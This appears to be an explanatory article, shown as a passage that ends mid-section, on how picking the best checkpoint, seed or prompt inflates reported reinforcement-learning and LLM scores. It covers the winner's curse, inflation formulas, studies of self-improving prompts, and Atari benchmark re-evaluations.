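# Optimistic Checkpoint Selection and Reporting in Reinforcement Learning

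## How does a training run become a reported score?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers save copies of the program, called checkpoints, during training. Optimistic checkpoint selection means picking the checkpoint that scored highest and presenting its score as the normal performance of the program, or of the method that trained it. Researchers also choose which training runs to count, which settings to use and how to run the test, and each choice can raise the published score.

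### Policies, runs and checkpoints

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. One attempt at a task is an episode, and the total reward from an episode is the return.

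The true performance of a policy π is its expected return, usually written J(π). This is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over all the episodes the policy could produce, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Researchers can only average a limited number of episodes, perhaps ten or fifty, so a score in a results table is nearly always an estimate of J(π) that depends partly on chance.

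A training run is one complete execution of a training method. Its random choices, such as the initial weights of a neural network, the exploratory actions, and the starting positions in a game, depend on the seed, a number that the researcher sets. "Five seeds" therefore usually means five separate runs. Each update makes a new policy, so a run produces a long sequence of policies. A checkpoint is a saved copy of one of these policies. A learning curve is a plot of scores against training time.

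Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a distinction from animal research. They compare one trained agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with fixed hyperparameters (training settings that a researcher chooses, such as the learning rate) to a subspecies of rat. Most papers make claims about the algorithm, sometimes based on only one trained agent.

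For language models the policy is the model itself, the state is a prompt and the action is an answer. Four abbreviations recur in this field:

- RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the language model to earn high marks from it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.
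- DPO, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model. It works on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and widens the gap between their probabilities. Lambert does not count it as a reinforcement learning algorithm, though it pursues the same goal as RLHF.
- RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checking function replaces the reward model and pays 1 for, say, a correct sum or a program that passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
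- GRPO, group relative policy optimization, is a common algorithm for RLVR. It samples several answers to one prompt and gives answer i the advantage (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, computed over the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

### Why performance rises and falls

In supervised learning, the data stay fixed while the model changes. A reinforcement learner collects data with its current policy, so each update also changes the data it collects next. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this input data non-stationarity. For example, a policy that gets slightly worse at reaching the interesting part of a maze gathers fewer examples from there, and may then get even worse at reaching it.

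Many algorithms also learn a value function, which predicts the return still to come from a given state. They train this prediction towards a target that includes the network's own prediction for the next state, a method called bootstrapping. The target therefore moves as the network learns. Errors in some estimates can also cause errors in later ones, as Bista (2026) notes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The danger is greatest when bootstrapping is combined with approximate values and data from a different policy, a combination called the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) treats these ingredients as matters of degree. For example, an algorithm can count several real rewards before it uses its own estimate, which weakens the effect of bootstrapping.

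Exploration adds deliberate randomness to a training run. A learner has to try actions that look bad to find out whether they are, and two runs that try different actions early on can end up with quite different policies.

The resulting swings are large enough to matter. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained agents on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds each, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each policy change). They estimated the return of every policy produced during training from 500 fixed starting states. Their degradation measure is 0 when the current policy is the best so far and 1 when it has fallen to the run's average or below. The median was 0.02 on a lunar landing task and 0.44 on a two-legged walker. A typical walker policy had therefore fallen a little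 under half of the way from the run's best return so far to its average.

Published learning curves tend to hide dips in performance because they average over seeds, and the dips fall at different times in different seeds. *For SALE* (2023) shows this by plotting the usual averaged curve beside the curve of a single seed. It also counts drops between nearby evaluations for TD3, another standard control algorithm, and finds that large drops were common even in the last million of five million training steps. Some runs never recover. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) cites work that links eventual collapse in PPO to a gradual loss of the network's capacity.

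The rise and fall also occurs with GRPO, where bootstrapping cannot be the cause because there is no learned value function. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. In their runs, GRPO's training reward improved at first and later lost much of the gain. They suggest this happens because GRPO spreads credit evenly over useful and useless commands, which is plausible, but the curves alone are not enough to confirm it. Standard DPO avoids the data loop because it trains on a fixed set of pairs, but its users still have to choose a checkpoint, a learning rate and a seed.

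### From twenty checkpoints to one number

In an invented example, a team trains a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, saves 20 checkpoints, and tests each one on 50 episodes. The true success rate, which we know because the example is invented, climbs to 64% at checkpoint 13, drops to 48% at checkpoint 17, and recovers to 58% at checkpoint 20. The measured scores vary around the true rates with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Checkpoint 13 scores 62%, slightly below its true rate. Checkpoint 15 has a true rate of 60% but by chance scores 70%, the highest score of the run. The last checkpoint scores 56%.

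The team must first choose a checkpoint. Final-checkpoint reporting gives 56, and maximum-over-training reporting gives 70. The team could also choose a checkpoint using one set of episodes (the selection set) and score it on fresh episodes (a held-out test), which would give about 60 for checkpoint 15. Software often makes this choice by default. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that the library Stable Baselines3 returns the last policy unless the user adds a selection step, while Sample Factory and RL Games pick the policy with the best recent training episodes.

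Lucky checkpoints can disrupt training as well as distort reported scores. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes how a checkpoint with favourable starting conditions can replace a better one as the saved "best" model and reset the counter that decides when to stop training. To guard against this, the researchers scored selected agents on 100 fixed test seeds and looked for the smallest subset that could distinguish typical improvements from noise. In their case, 50 seeds were enough. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of pole balancing on a physical cart, found that its evaluations favoured earlier policies because each one began wherever training had left the cart.

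Suppose the team then trains with five seeds, and the final checkpoints score 56, 60, 22, 52 and 58. The highest scores within those runs are 70, 72, 38, 66 and 70. The third run plainly went wrong, and someone may argue for excluding it as the result of a bug.

The team also tried three learning rates, and the scores above come from the best one. If the team chose that learning rate by looking at these same scores, it repeated the checkpoint problem when choosing a hyperparameter. Hyperparameter searches are normal practice. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, then a narrower sweep, then several seeds on the best few settings.

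Test settings can change the score even when the learning algorithm stays the same. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on Mountain Car, a toy task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, and varied only the episode cutoff. The results looked much better and much more consistent with a cutoff of 200 steps than with 10,000. For language models, the equivalent settings include the randomness of sampling, the length limit and the number of attempts. Five tries at a task give a higher score if any single success counts than if the tester averages them.

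Finally the team has to aggregate. It can print a mean, a median, or an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. Here is what the same five runs can yield:

| What the team prints | Score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Final checkpoint, mean of five runs | 49.6 |
| Final checkpoint, median of five runs | 56 |
| Final checkpoint, mean without the failed run | 56.5 |
| Highest score in each run, mean of five runs | 63.2 |
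| Highest score in each run, median of five runs | 70 |
| Highest score in the best run | 72 |

Papers differ in how much of this chain they report, and Li and colleagues document theirs well. They trained for 150 updates, tested checkpoints periodically on 54 to 65 validation tasks (depending on the model and the training data), and kept each method's checkpoint with the highest success rate. They then scored it on Terminal-Bench, a separate benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, with five attempts per task and three repeats of the whole evaluation. With the smaller model and one of the two training sets, GRPO's chosen checkpoint scored 11.09% on version 2.0 of the benchmark, compared with 15.28% for the model before training. The highest validation success rate evidently did not guarantee an improvement on the benchmark. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), a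 study of robot control, used the final checkpoint throughout, at step 30,000 for one benchmark and step 52,299 for the other, instead of selecting checkpoints by evaluation success.

### Test noise and training variation

Li and colleagues report GRPO's score as 11.09 ± 0.26. The 0.26 is the standard deviation over three evaluations of one fixed checkpoint, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change if GRPO were trained again. They acknowledge that measuring variation between trained policies would take separate training runs. Their own method scored 25.24 in the same setting, and a gap of 14 points may well persist with new seeds. Elsewhere in the table, two rival algorithms scored 17.23 and 15.13, and that smaller gap is much harder to interpret.

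Test noise comes from the episodes, the sampling of answers and sometimes the hardware. Lambert reports that the team developing Olmo 3, an open language model, ran each evaluation three times on 14 models. The average standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.25 on MATH, two question-answering benchmarks. More testing reduces this noise. For instance, repeating a noisy coding benchmark ten times per model made its score stable.

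More testing does nothing about the variation between runs. Suppose that true performance varies between runs with variance σ²(run), and that single-episode scores vary with variance σ²(test). The average over R runs, each tested on n independent episodes, then has variance

σ²(run)/R + σ²(test)/(R·n)

and raising n shrinks only the second term. In the invented experiment the five final scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points, where test noise alone would produce about 7. Most of the spread comes from the training, and from one bad run in particular. With many more runs the shape of the distribution starts to show. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car with DQN, a classic value-based algorithm. The mean return was about −425, but the most likely result for a single agent was about −450, and some agents reached −250.

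Experiments must be designed to separate differences between training seeds from noise in the evaluation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) studies imitation learning, where a robot copies human examples and the same problem arises. In twelve pairs of tests, the researchers ran the same checkpoint twice on the same ten object placements. They then checked whether training seeds differed by more than these repeated tests could explain. For a method called ACT, seeds trained on the same amount of data differed no more than chance could explain. For SmolVLA, the seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all.

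The word "seed" can also cause confusion because it can refer to evaluation rather than training. The world-action study reports three seed groups and 1,500 trials per model and visual condition. Those seeds set the test scenes and the randomness in the model's actions, so the three groups are not three training runs.

### Four things a score can mean

Write π(s,t) for the policy at checkpoint t of the run with seed s, and T for the last checkpoint. A single "score" may then be an estimate of any of these:

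- The final model's performance, J(π(s,T)). In the invented run this is 58%.
- The best visited model's performance, the maximum over t of J(π(s,t)). Here it is 64%.
- The method's average over runs, which is the mean over seeds of J(π(s,T)) with hyperparameters fixed beforehand. A team can also average whichever checkpoint a stated rule picks, as long as the rule is part of the method.
- The method's performance after a stated amount of tuning. This is the same average, at the hyperparameters that a search of known size picked out.

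The highest measured score, 70%, overstates the true performance of the chosen checkpoint (60%) and even of the best checkpoint in the run (64%). This is an instance of the winner's curse. The 49.6 in the table should be labeled as tuned performance, because the team chose the best of three learning rates. Five new runs at that learning rate would probably average a little less.

All four quantities are worth knowing. A factory that will install one controller needs to know how well that controller works, even if many other training runs failed, and choosing a good checkpoint for it can be sound. Lambert makes the same point about language models, since a team releases one final model, which can benefit from being a positive outlier. Someone deciding which algorithm to use next year needs the average over runs. Someone introducing a new algorithm may reasonably ask how well it can do with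 careful tuning, which Patterson and colleagues call idealized performance, as long as they report how much tuning they did.

A comparison can be misleading when two columns of a table hold different quantities. Suppose a second team repeats the block-stacking experiment with the same method under a new name and gets exactly the same results. It reports the average of its five highest scores, 63.2, next to the first team's final-checkpoint average of 49.6. The table then shows a 13.6-point improvement, although the two methods are identical.

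## How much does reporting the best of many scores inflate it?

In the block-stacking example, checkpoint 15 scored 70% although its true success rate was 60%. A team should expect an error of roughly this size when it tests 20 checkpoints on 50 episodes each and publishes the highest score. The average error depends mainly on how noisy the scores are and how many there are, and it is easy to calculate under simple assumptions.

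### The highest of K noisy scores

Suppose a run leaves K checkpoints with the same true performance μ. Each measured score equals μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation e. The score of a checkpoint chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest of the K scores is too high on average because its error is usually positive.

The expected highest score is μ + e·k(K), where k(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). All K draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the probability that one draw does. The derivative of that expression is the density of the maximum, so

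k(K) = ∫ x · K · Φ(x)^(K−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and the integral runs over all x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which also covers the second-highest draw, the third-highest and so on. A computer can evaluate it numerically. A popular shortcut, √(2 ln K), is much too high for the numbers that matter here: it gives 2.45 for 20 draws, and the correct value is 1.87.

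If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested on 100 episodes, the standard error of each score is 5 percentage points, from the formula √(p(1−p)/n) for a success rate p over n episodes. The expected highest score is 50 + 1.87 × 5, or about 59.3%, so reporting it overstates the true success rate by about 9.3 points on average. The chance that at least one of the 20 scores exceeds 55% is about 97%.

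Here is the expected inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of equally good checkpoints with a true success rate of 50%:

| Checkpoints compared | k(K) | 25 episodes each | 100 episodes each | 400 episodes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
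| 20 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

Going from 20 checkpoints to 100 adds about a third to the inflation, whereas going from 400 episodes to 100 doubles it.

Averaging over seeds does not reduce this inflation. If five runs of this kind each contribute their highest score, the expected average is still 59.3, with a standard error of only about 1.2 points. A reader who sees 59.3 ± 1.2 would reasonably rule out the true score of 50. More seeds would make the error bar even narrower.

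### The optimizer's curse

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the version relevant here, which they called the optimizer's curse. A firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, but on average that project turns out to be worth less than estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, credits them with the term and mentions overlapping work that Gelman and coauthors had done independently.

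The curse does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

measured(c) − true(c) ≥ measured(c) − true(b) ≥ measured(b) − true(b)

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than b, and the right one holds because c has the highest measured score. If the scores are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the average error of the chosen option is zero or more. This is true even if the errors are not independent.

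The proof assumes that each score is right on average before selection. If the scoring method has systematic errors, fresh data may not correct the inflation. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a refugee placement problem in which no policy for assigning refugees to cities could beat random assignment. A standard evaluation, which predicts each refugee's outcome with a fitted model, still reported employment gains of around 60%. They also show that using separate models to choose the policy and to evaluate it does not rule out such errors. I expect a similar problem when a learned reward model both picks the checkpoint and supplies the published score, because the selection favours answers that the reward model overrates.

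### When some checkpoints really are better

Real checkpoints differ in quality, and then choosing the highest score does some good. Let true performance vary between checkpoints with standard deviation s, again following a normal distribution. Measured scores then vary with standard deviation √(s² + e²), so the expected highest score lies k(K)·√(s² + e²) above the run's average. True differences account for a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in the scores, and on average the chosen checkpoint keeps that same fraction of its apparent advantage. The rest is luck:

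real gain = k(K) · s² / √(s² + e²)

overstatement = k(K) · e² / √(s² + e²)

Suppose the 20 checkpoints average 50% and both s and e are 5 points. The expected highest score is 63.2%, and the expected true rate of the checkpoint with that score is 56.6%. On average, selecting this checkpoint gains 6.6 real points over the average checkpoint, and the published score overstates its true rate by another 6.6 points.

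The truly best of the 20 has an expected rate of 59.3%, so the team also loses 2.7 points by sometimes picking the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these errors for online experiments in which a company tries several options and deploys the winner. The amount by which the winning score overstates the chosen option (6.6 points here) equals the amount by which it overstates the truly best option (3.9) plus the regret, which is the loss from not deploying the best option (2.7).

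The bias is largest when the checkpoints are equally good, and it shrinks rather slowly as the differences between them grow. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper includes an example with three options whose true values are Δ standard errors apart. A simulation error made the published figures too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. At Δ = 1, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At Δ = 2, it is still 0.21, even though the best option is selected 92% of the time. The uncorrected figures still appear in Ben-Haim's notes.

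When a learning curve climbs steadily, the early checkpoints score too low to be selected, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than the number saved. Inflation comes closest to the worst case when the curve has a long plateau.

### Shared errors and reused tests

When a team tests every checkpoint on the same episodes or questions, the errors in the scores are correlated. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together, which cannot help one checkpoint beat another. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be high or low. If the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one is high is 75%. If they always move together, the chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears.

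For equally good checkpoints whose errors have correlation ρ, the inflation is k(K)·e·√(1−ρ). In the main example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 9.3 points to 6.6, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 3.0. Neighbouring checkpoints of a language model may well have highly correlated errors, because they give many of the same answers. The shared error still affects the published number. It averages zero over many possible test sets, but an unusually easy test set will make every checkpoint's score too high.

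Retesting the selected checkpoint on the same episodes does not remove the inflation. A deterministic policy that starts from the same 100 states in a deterministic simulator produces the same 100 results. Using one set of episodes for several decisions also increases the inflation, because the checkpoint is chosen from more scores. A team that saves 20 checkpoints at each of three learning rates and keeps the best overall has taken the highest of 60 scores. If all 60 checkpoints are equally good, the inflation rises from 9.3 points with 20 scores to 11.6 with 60.

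### Why the inflation favours some methods

Reporting the best score can change how methods rank, because the inflation depends on how each team tests. Suppose two methods both have a true success rate of 50% throughout training, and both teams use 100 episodes per evaluation. The expected highest score is 57.7% for a team that evaluates 10 times and 62.5% for a team that evaluates 100 times. Using fewer episodes makes each score noisier, which can have a larger effect. If both teams evaluate 20 checkpoints, the expected highest score is 54.7% with 400 episodes per checkpoint and 68.7% with 25, a difference of 14 points.

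Reporting the highest score also favors unstable methods. If s rises from 5 points to 10 in the earlier example, the expected highest score rises from 63.2% to 70.9%, while the average over the run stays the same. Much of this increase is useful to someone who can save and test checkpoints, since the chosen checkpoint has an expected true rate of 66.7%. Someone who trains to the end and deploys the result would get 50% on average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) conclude that maximum-over-training scores are generally not comparable with end-of-training scores. They attribute part of the apparent lead of two Atari methods, CURL and SUNRISE, to evaluation protocols that reported a maximum.

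### A test on prompts that rewrite themselves

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this theory on language models that improve their own instructions. Their loops select prompts, not reinforcement learning checkpoints, and the model's weights never change. But the selection step is much the same, because both methods score several candidates on a limited set of items and keep the one with the highest score.

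In each round, a Qwen model sees its current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. The main runs last 20 rounds and use the same selection set throughout. The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang kept another 600 items per task out of the loop to estimate each instruction's true performance.

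Their formula for the overstatement is

(1 − h²) · σ · k(K) + E[c]

Here σ² = s² + e², h² = s²/σ², and e covers only the error specific to each candidate. All candidates in a round share the error c, because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. On a fresh selection set, E[c] is zero and the formula reduces to the overstatement derived above, k(K)·e²/√(s² + e²).

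To check the formula, Hu and Tang scored every candidate in some runs on the 600 held-out items. They repeatedly split those items, picked each round's winner on one part and measured it on the other. When they used 16 items for picking, the winner kept only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage over the round's average. The formula predicted this share with a mean absolute error of 6.4 percentage points across nine settings. The error fell to 3.4 points when they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the observed one, which included some disastrous rewrites. Those rewrites increase s but never win, so assuming a normal distribution makes the scores look too reliable. Training runs that occasionally collapse would probably cause the same problem.

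A harder check used the loops' actual decisions, with the spread of true effects estimated from separate pilot runs. The loop adopts an instruction only if it appears to be an improvement, and this extra filter raises the bias. Hu and Tang give the example of a single candidate that is truly one standard error worse than the current instruction. Its measured effect is unbiased overall, but when it appears to be an improvement, the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. The same applies to a researcher who tests one new method and writes it up only if it beats the baseline.

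For the 72 instructions adopted in the first round, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 selection items (9.0 predicted), 3.2 with 64 (3.8 predicted), and 0.1 with 256 (1.3 predicted). Predictions for individual settings were much further off. On Banking77 with 16 items, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though that comparison rests on only four adoptions. The theory is about right on average, but that is not enough to correct a single published score.

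The main results come from a pre-registered study with four combinations of model and task and eight seeds each. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings but not quite in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058). On that task, loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

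These numbers roughly fit the formula. Using 16 times as many items cuts e to a quarter, which should reduce the overstatement by a factor of 4 if the candidates are equally good and by up to 16 if real differences are much larger than the noise. The observed factors ranged from 4 on GSM8K to about 13 on TREC with the larger model. This is only a loose check because the formula assumes a new selection set in every round.

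Reusing the set let luck accumulate. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. Each later adoption added less than the fresh-set formula implies (5.2 points instead of 9.7). Hu and Tang suggest that this is because a current instruction with a lucky score is hard to beat, so fewer lucky challengers are adopted, an effect they call lock-in. Their data are consistent with this explanation but do not isolate the cause.

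They also examined two existing prompt optimizers. One of them, GEPA, rewrites instructions after reflecting on failures and returns the version with the highest validation score. With 16 validation items, the apparent gain based on that score was 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K the apparent gain was 6.2 points, but the program was 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 items, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points. In longer searches, the overstatement on TREC with 16 items reached 26.5 points. By then the 16-item version had 91 candidates to choose from and the 256-item version had 9, so the larger overstatement with 16 items came from having more candidates as well as noisier scores. GEPA's published results use separate test sets, so this problem does not affect them.

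MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions, overstated its gains by less than GEPA did. On Banking77 the overstatement was 6.6 points with 16 items and 2.4 with 256, a difference that could easily be chance. The instructions it chose with 16 items scored 1.6 points worse than the starting instruction. The formula matched the general pattern for both optimizers but not the amounts. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount, while MIPROv2's overstatement on TREC with 16 items was 5.5 points, below the predicted 9.0.

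The bias could be larger or smaller for reinforcement learning checkpoints than for these prompts. Random episodes add noise that a fixed set of questions does not, and Hu and Tang expect a larger winner's curse to the extent that this noise affects each candidate separately. But neighbouring checkpoints may resemble one another more than rewritten instructions do, which would reduce the bias.

### Running a method N times and keeping the best

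A common defence of publishing the best of several runs is that users can also train N times and keep the best model. Birattari and Dorigo (2007), who work on randomized search algorithms, accept that users may do this but reject the best result as a measure of an algorithm's performance, because another researcher cannot reproduce it.

Agarwal and colleagues answer that this user is running a different method from A, called Aᴺ, which trains N models with A and returns the best. The best of N runs is therefore a single run of Aᴺ. Because its result is also random, a proper evaluation needs several runs of Aᴺ.

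For example, suppose the true performance of A varies between runs with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five runs has a standard error of 4.5 points. The best of five has an expected value of 61.6% and a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so one best-of-five result estimates A⁵ less precisely than the average of five runs estimates A. Matching that precision requires repeating the best-of-five procedure two or three times, for a total of 10 to 15 runs. The example assumes the team knows which run is truly best. In practice, the team chooses by test scores and needs fresh episodes to score the run it selects.

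Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define the quantity that such an evaluation should estimate. They study searches over prompts and programs, and distinguish the candidate that happened to look best on one sample from the performance to expect after running the whole search again and using whatever it returns. For a search with budget B, the second quantity is

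θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))]

where D is the data used for the search, â is the candidate it returns, W is a new task and μ is the expected score. The average runs over the search data, the search's own randomness and the new task. The budget belongs in the definition because a larger search usually returns something different. In a comparison, a rival to A⁵ should therefore also get five runs, or one run with five times the computation.

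## What happened when published game and robotics results were re-evaluated?

Much of the evidence comes from Atari games. In 2013 Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs dozens of these games in an emulator so that a program can play them. For their own benchmark results, they trained for a fixed number of episodes, stopped learning, and averaged the score over a set of test episodes. Later researchers used other procedures but often compared the results anyway. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how the procedures diverged.

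### From the best policy to the last hundred episodes

In 2015, DQN became the first algorithm to reach human-level scores on a large fraction of the games, and many later papers copied its new evaluation method. According to Machado and colleagues, the DQN team tested the policy regularly during training, and at the end ran the best policy through further episodes without learning. If those episodes are fresh, the final score is free of the winner's curse, but it still describes the best policy of the run and gives little information about the last one. If a paper skips the second evaluation and reports the best score from training, the score is also subject to the winner's curse.

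Accounts differ on how the 2015 DQN paper used the maximum evaluation score reached during training. Agarwal and colleagues list it among the papers that reported that maximum, along with Agent57 (2020) and one of Agarwal's own earlier papers. Machado and colleagues say the DQN team used the maximum only to choose the policy. Agarwal and colleagues also cite papers that took a maximum across several runs, including one by Jaderberg and colleagues in 2016 and one by Espeholt and colleagues in 2018.

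Machado and colleagues use the game Centipede to show that reporting only the best policy can hide a later collapse in performance. Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm that they ran on hand-designed image features, reached a high score early, but its score then collapsed. DQN was more stable, though its best score was much lower. Sarsa(λ) looks clearly better when judged by its best policy, and it is also ahead on the area under the learning curve, another common summary.

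"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends averaging scores over the last k episodes of training. Its own benchmark uses the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This rule has no separate test phase, so nobody picks a checkpoint, and a run that has collapsed gets a low score. However, the average includes exploratory moves and covers a policy that is still changing, so it describes the learning process better than it describes any model that someone could save and use.

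In the original Arcade Learning Environment, retesting the best policy may repeat the earlier test, because every game starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same outcome. Machado and colleagues used the Brute, a program that records the sequences of moves it has tried and mostly repeats the best one, to demonstrate the problem. Under an earlier protocol, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. They introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator repeat the previous action with 25% probability at each step. With this change, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. DQN's score fell from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and rose from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders.

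### One hundred runs of each algorithm

Atari 100k is a smaller benchmark for algorithms that learn quickly. It has 26 games and allows 100,000 steps of training on each, about two hours of play. Researchers rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1, average each game's scores over its runs, and usually report the median of the 26 averages. Most published results use three or five runs per game.

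*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which introduced the last algorithm in this table, lists these medians:

| Algorithm | Main idea | Runs | Published median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DER | Rainbow, an improved DQN, with settings tuned for little data | 5 | 0.161 |
| OTR | Rainbow with more updates per step of play | 5 | 0.204 |
| CURL | DER plus an extra task of matching two crops of the same images | 20 | 0.175 |
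| DrQ | Small random changes to the images | 5 | 0.268 |
| SPR | An extra task of predicting the network's own future representations | 10 | 0.415 |

Agarwal and colleagues trained each of these algorithms 100 times on every game and scored each trained agent over 100 episodes. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs, matching the sizes used in the publications, and computed the median for each set. The spread of those medians shows what the original teams might have reported with different luck. The study, which also included a second version of DrQ and 100 extra runs of DER, took 18,200 training runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

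The medians varied widely between draws, and some published values were far above or below the average for their algorithm. For example, OTR's published median is higher than DER's, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be the better algorithm. Part of this reversal could be due to new code or a changed setting rather than luck with seeds. Agarwal and colleagues had to write their own versions of both algorithms because no open code was available, and their DER added up 10 real rewards before estimating the rest, while the original added up 20.

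SPR's lead over DrQ also shrank, from 0.147 between the published medians to an average of 0.08 in the re-evaluation. A setting had changed here too. The original DrQ code made 5% of its moves at random during testing, while the 0.08 is for a version that used the more usual, much lower rate. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for SPR's improvement over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18.

*CURL* (2020) reports the scores of all 20 of its runs, and their spread explains why such intervals are so wide. On the game Frostbite, the scores range from 255 to 2,869, with a mean of 1,181. An earlier version of the paper used only three runs, and three runs drawn from this list could average less than 260 or more than 2,500. Fixing the seeds would not have solved this, because GPU computations are not fully repeatable. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the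 two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

With few runs, the median across games is also biased. Suppose one game always gives a score of 0.1, a second always gives 0.2, and a third gives either 0 or 0.6 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.3. The true median is 0.2. With one run per game, the median is 0.1 when the third score is 0 and 0.2 when it is 0.6, so the expected median is 0.15. With two runs per game, it rises to 0.175.

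In the real data, the size and direction of this bias depended on the algorithm. SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of its improvement over DrQ. A difference that large can appear in a results table even if every team reports its final checkpoints and leaves out no results.

Agarwal and colleagues then checked how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement. They compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. Even two sets of 100 unaltered SPR runs could differ by 20%. They needed fewer runs with the interquartile mean.

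All of these scores come from the end of training, so checkpoint selection did not contribute to the instability. The case study measures how much the scores vary by chance before anyone selects among them.

The same is true of the other benchmarks that Agarwal and colleagues examined, mostly with scores supplied by the original researchers. On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, UCB-DrAC had supposedly improved on another method, PLR, but had only a 40–50% chance of outscoring it on a randomly chosen game. That measure ignores the size of each win, so a method could lose most games narrowly and still have the higher average. These analyses mainly show that the original claims were too confident, and they do not show that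 anyone picked favourable checkpoints.

### Giving the older baseline the same treatment

To test the effect of selection itself, Agarwal and colleagues applied to DER the reporting rules of two methods built on DER or a close relative of it.

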